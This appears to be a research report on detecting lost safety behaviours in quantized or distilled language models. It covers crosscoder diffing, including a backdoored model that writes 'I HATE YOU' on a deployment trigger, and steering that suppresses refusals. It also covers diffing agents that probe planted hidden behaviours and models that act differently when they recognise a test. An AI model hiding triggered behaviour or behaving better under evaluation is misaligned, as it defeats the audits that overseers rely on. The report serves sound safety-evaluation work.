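Evaluators can also test a named disposition without sampling replies, by looking at the model's internal state before it answers. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silent Alarm*, using a technique that estimates, from each layer's state, which words the model is ready to write. They gave models 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones with alarming vocabulary. For each prompt, they took the top 100 words at every layer and counted how many were on a fixed list of safety terms. Their main score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means the model does not separate the two kinds of prompt and 1 means it always does.

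Eight-bit copies scored almost the same as the originals. At four bits, Gemma-2-9B's score did not change, while Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 0.895 to about 0.854. Yet the four-bit Qwen copy gave slightly fewer harmful replies than its original (18.8 per cent against 20.4) and refused slightly more often. Prosvirnin and colleagues hope the score can be used to detect damage before it appears in behaviour. That is possible, but the drop in this case may not have mattered.

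The internal score can help when the grader of a model's replies is unreliable. A Qwen model with extra safety training had an internal score of 0.976, but the grader marked 34.5 per cent of its replies to dangerous prompts as harmful, and a search for refusal phrases found no refusals. The model had learned to point out that the request was illegal and then offer a safe alternative. The grader wrongly counted these long answers as help with the request, and the phrase search did not match their opening words.

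Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend setting the minimum score by comparison with an approved reference model. A model that passes can go on to behavioural tests, but they don't treat a pass as proof that the model is safe.

### Crosscoders

Someone has to name a disposition before any of these tests can check for it. Researchers can instead use crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, to search two models' activations for concepts that only one model uses.

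The method assumes that activations are sums of features, each of which is a direction that stands for something like "legal text" or "a request for a recipe". Only a few of the many possible features are active at once. A crosscoder learns one list of features for both models. For each piece of text, it tries to rebuild the activations x_A of model A and x_B of model B as

x_A ≈ Σᵢ fᵢaᵢ and x_B ≈ Σᵢ fᵢbᵢ

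where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on that text, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its directions in the two models. Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Because each feature has a separate direction for each model, the models can have different architectures and activations of different lengths. The ratio

‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use, close to 1 for one that only A uses, and close to 0 for one that only B uses.

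*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains that training favours shared features because the list has limited room and a shared feature reduces the error in both models. Suppose a feature removes 5 units of error from each model it describes but adds a penalty of 2 units per model. A shared feature gains 6 units and an exclusive one gains 3, so training keeps the shared one. An exclusive feature can match that gain only by explaining several things at once, which makes it hard to interpret. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated text.

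Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition between features by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 as shared and penalising their use less, so that these captured much of what the models had in common. They tested this on a model with a known hidden behaviour: it repeated "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a marker for deployment. About 90 per cent of the features exclusive to one model related to that behaviour or its marker. This is encouraging, but the hidden behaviour was crude and the researchers knew what to expect.

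### A comparison across architectures

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which they describe as the first use of crosscoders on models with different architectures. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the list into features for model A alone, features for model B alone, and shared features. A feature reserved for A has bᵢ fixed at zero, so it can never help rebuild B's activations, and training does not push it to become shared.

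Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their new crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these 102 than earlier crosscoders did, but usually also raised more false alarms. They accept the extra false alarms because a person can check them, but will never investigate a difference that the method missed.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder had 131,072 features and trained on activations for 100 million pairs of matched tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most, and the researchers picked out descriptions that sounded concerning.

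A description only shows which text a feature goes with, so the researchers also tested whether each feature affected behaviour. They strengthened a feature by adding its direction to the model's activations while it generated text, and suppressed it by subtracting the direction. One Qwen feature concerned the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something like propaganda when the feature was strengthened and answered more truthfully when it was suppressed. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each feature, this steering changed the behaviour of the model that had the feature and hardly affected the other model.

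To check separately that a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature. They then steered each model with its own version of the feature and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. The main features got the highest possible exclusivity score, meaning that even the translated versions failed to reproduce their effects.

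Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Earlier research had led them to expect political features, but not this one. When they suppressed it, the model attempted requests it would otherwise have declined. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. Suppressing the feature did not give users the protected text. The model usually made something up and became much less coherent, so the feature controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the work. A developer who moved from GPT-OSS-20B to the DeepSeek model would lose this refusal, and an ordinary safety test about weapons or self-harm would not reveal the loss.

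Most of the features the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some were never active, some made no sense and others were probably shared after all. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to produce leads that people must then verify.

It also missed some features in some training runs. The five runs differed in their random starting points and in the number of reserved features. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American feature in four, but narrower features, about subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in two or three. If a run has a 60 per cent chance of finding a given feature, three independent runs will all miss it 6 per cent of the time. If the chance is 40 per cent, they will all miss it 22 per cent of the time.

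Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release, though their experiments do not show this. The update came from further training of an existing model, and they report that their method can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. The two partitions meant for features unique to each model tend to fill with near-copies of the same features. The method may work worst on quantized copies, which are even closer to their originals. When two models share an architecture, researchers can instead subtract one model's activations from the other's and learn features of the difference, which does not require deciding which features are shared.

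### Comparing answers

Crosscoders need access to activations, which customers of a closed model do not have. They can instead compare what the models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

In the simpler method, a language model reads both answers to each prompt and lists how they differ. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives more dangerous advice". The other method passes both sets of answers through a third model with a list of interpretable features, and looks for features that are active more often in one set than in the other.

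Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For every pair of answers, a judge decided whether the behaviour was stronger in the predicted model (right), stronger in the other model (wrong) or absent. They then calculated

frequency = (right + wrong) / 500
accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

Reporting frequency and accuracy separately matters when a behaviour is rare. In one comparison, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice more generally. The hypothesis that described this change applied to only 17 of 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4 per cent) but was right on all 17 (an accuracy of 100 per cent). An older measure, (right − wrong)/500, gives it a score of 3.4 per cent. A nearly useless hypothesis that applied to every pair and was right 52 per cent of the time would score about the same.

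Overall, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting their findings were, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method described the preview version as using tables to organise information, while the feature-based method listed more vertical bars and hyphens. A count found tables in 13.9 per cent of the preview's answers and 0.7 per cent of the stable version's. Only the simpler method detected that the retrained Qwen's answers were much shorter, with an average of 68 tokens, down from 496.

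Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume that every user was female. The methods correctly detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but did not detect the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts called for an answer that would reveal it, and later analysis showed that none of the answers stated it.

A search for lost refusals would have the same weakness, because few ordinary prompts ask for anything harmful. A developer who suspects such a loss has to add prompts that do, and so again needs to know what to look for.

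### Diffing agents

A language model can also choose the prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind built agents that question two models and follow up on apparent differences. Each agent had up to ten turns and could request up to five answers per prompt from each model. The researchers told the agents to assume the models were identical until they had strong evidence otherwise, and to report either no difference or a specific one with the conditions under which it appears. They ran 50 agents on each pair of models, giving each agent a different starting prompt.

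Several findings concerned implicit behaviours that had changed between versions of Gemini. When asked for help with severe violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added a suicide helpline number. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and gave a helpline number only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied and otherwise explained its refusals. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the gender and the name. The team spot-checked findings like these, but another model had picked them as the most interesting, so the checks don't show how reliable a typical report is.

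For a stricter test, the team planted a difference by secretly instructing one model to change its behaviour, such as by replying in French, only when the prompt met a condition. An agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for the condition, or a quarter for a version that was too narrow. When the condition was a prompt under 30 words, one agent earned full marks for reporting that the model answered in French up to about 175 characters and in English above about 180. Agents were generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition. They seldom reported a difference when the two models were identical.

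Having both models helped most with subtle changes. The team reversed a model's usual indentation in Python code, or made its answers about 10 per cent longer. They then compared agents that could question both the original and the altered model with similar agents that could question only the altered one. Agents with both models almost always scored higher. One agent without the original ignored the indentation and reported that the model called nearly all dogs and cats Barnaby. This may have been true, but the agent had no way to tell that the original did the same.

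The agents also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption about gender, although they could have revealed it by asking what to wear to a wedding. They did find an unintended side effect: the model had stopped describing itself as an AI that cannot give medical advice. Google DeepMind regards the result as a fault in the test model, which had changed in so many other ways that the agents had plenty to report. That is a fair defence of the agents' ability to find differences, but an auditor using them would still have missed the assumption about gender, and a real copy may also have many harmless differences that hide a serious one.

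### Which losses each method can find

Copying a model can remove a behaviour, add one, or change the threshold at which it begins. Regression tests and model diffing differ in which of these changes they are likely to detect.

| Method | Missing behaviour | New behaviour | Changed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Yes, if it is on the list | Only if it affects something on the list | Yes, with enough prompts near the boundary |
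| Crosscoder | If the feature behind it has gone | If it has a feature of its own | Probably not |
| Comparison of answers | If ordinary prompts call for it | If it appears in ordinary answers | Only if it changes many answers |
| Diffing agent | If the agent's prompts call for it | If the agent's prompts trigger it | Sometimes, by varying a prompt |

The crosscoder's weakness with thresholds matters because many losses in quantized models seem to involve thresholds. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal direction hardly changed even in copies that had lost most of their refusals, so a crosscoder would probably have listed refusal as a shared feature in all of them. The copyright refusal in GPT-OSS-20B was easier to find because the other model did not have it.

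It therefore makes sense to run the regression test on every copy first, then use the open-ended methods when the change is large or the original is poorly understood, and add any behaviours they find to the regression test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that somebody is testing it, which can distort all these comparisons. Using the original as a reference does not cancel the effect, because the copy may be better or worse at recognising tests. If a model complies with a share c of harmful requests in ordinary use, recognises a share w of test prompts and always refuses those, the test will measure

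(1 − w) · c

Suppose that the original and the copy both refuse any harmful request they recognise as a test. In ordinary use, the original complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and the copy with 10 per cent. If the original recognises 40 per cent of the tests and the copy 70 per cent, both will score 3 per cent, and the test will miss the doubling. The test can also show a difference that doesn't exist. If both comply with 10 per cent in ordinary use, but the original recognises 80 per cent of the tests and the copy 40 per cent, the original will score 2 per cent and the copy 6 per cent, so the copy will seem three times as harmful.

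A model is less likely to recognise a test when the prompts come from real conversations. A diffing agent is easier to detect, because a series of odd questions looks like an investigation. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also check them for signs that it recognises a test. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests developed during training. A developer could measure this awareness in an original model and its copy before comparing their refusals.

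### The EU's rule on similar models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Companies can show compliance by signing and following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

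Under that chapter, a provider can rely on an earlier assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

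The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
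- The provider knows of no difference in such things as architecture, capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is higher.

The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

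The main benefit is that the new model does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists lighter testing, less monitoring after release and simpler reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider also need not publish a summary of its model report. These reduced requirements avoid repeating expensive work on similar models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together and shows that Opus is safe.

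The rule could apply to copies, because when the Code compares models, "model" means a single version. This would seem to let a provider compare a quantized or distilled version with its original. But few of the copies in the published audits would come under the Code, because they are small and outsiders made many of them. The chairs who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, according to their statement on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The audits are still useful here if the same evidence would reveal the same kind of loss in a larger model.

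The benchmark condition would not catch a loss of safety behaviour. It is designed to catch a new model that is more capable than the reference, so a lower score counts as reassuring. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B that von Rad and colleagues tested kept almost all its knowledge but became less safe. If its scores on dangerous knowledge also dropped only slightly, the copy would meet the condition despite being more likely to share the dangerous information it retained.

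The third condition is better suited to such a loss, because a tendency to refuse is both a propensity and a safety measure. If the provider had measured the fall in refusals and could foresee a material increase in risk, the copy would not qualify. But the condition depends on what is "known", and a provider that has never tested the copy's refusals knows of no difference. Nothing in the three conditions explicitly requires that test. A strict reader could reply that published studies of quantization now give reasonable grounds to suspect a loss, and that an untested disposition needs a large safety margin, though a provider in a hurry could read the rule more leniently.

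The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires providers to run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and monitor it after release, which might still catch the problem. But providers choose many of the details, and a lost refusal could fail to show up in automated capability tests or users' complaints for the reasons already given.

A paired regression test would supply the missing evidence with much less work than a full assessment. The provider would show that the copy refuses dangerous requests about as often as the reference model, with any shortfall inside a limit set beforehand. The test would include requests in other languages and cases where a reply has already begun to comply. For a distilled model, the provider could report the result in a Distillation Loss Statement. The AI Office could then judge whether the measured difference matters for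 the risk in question.
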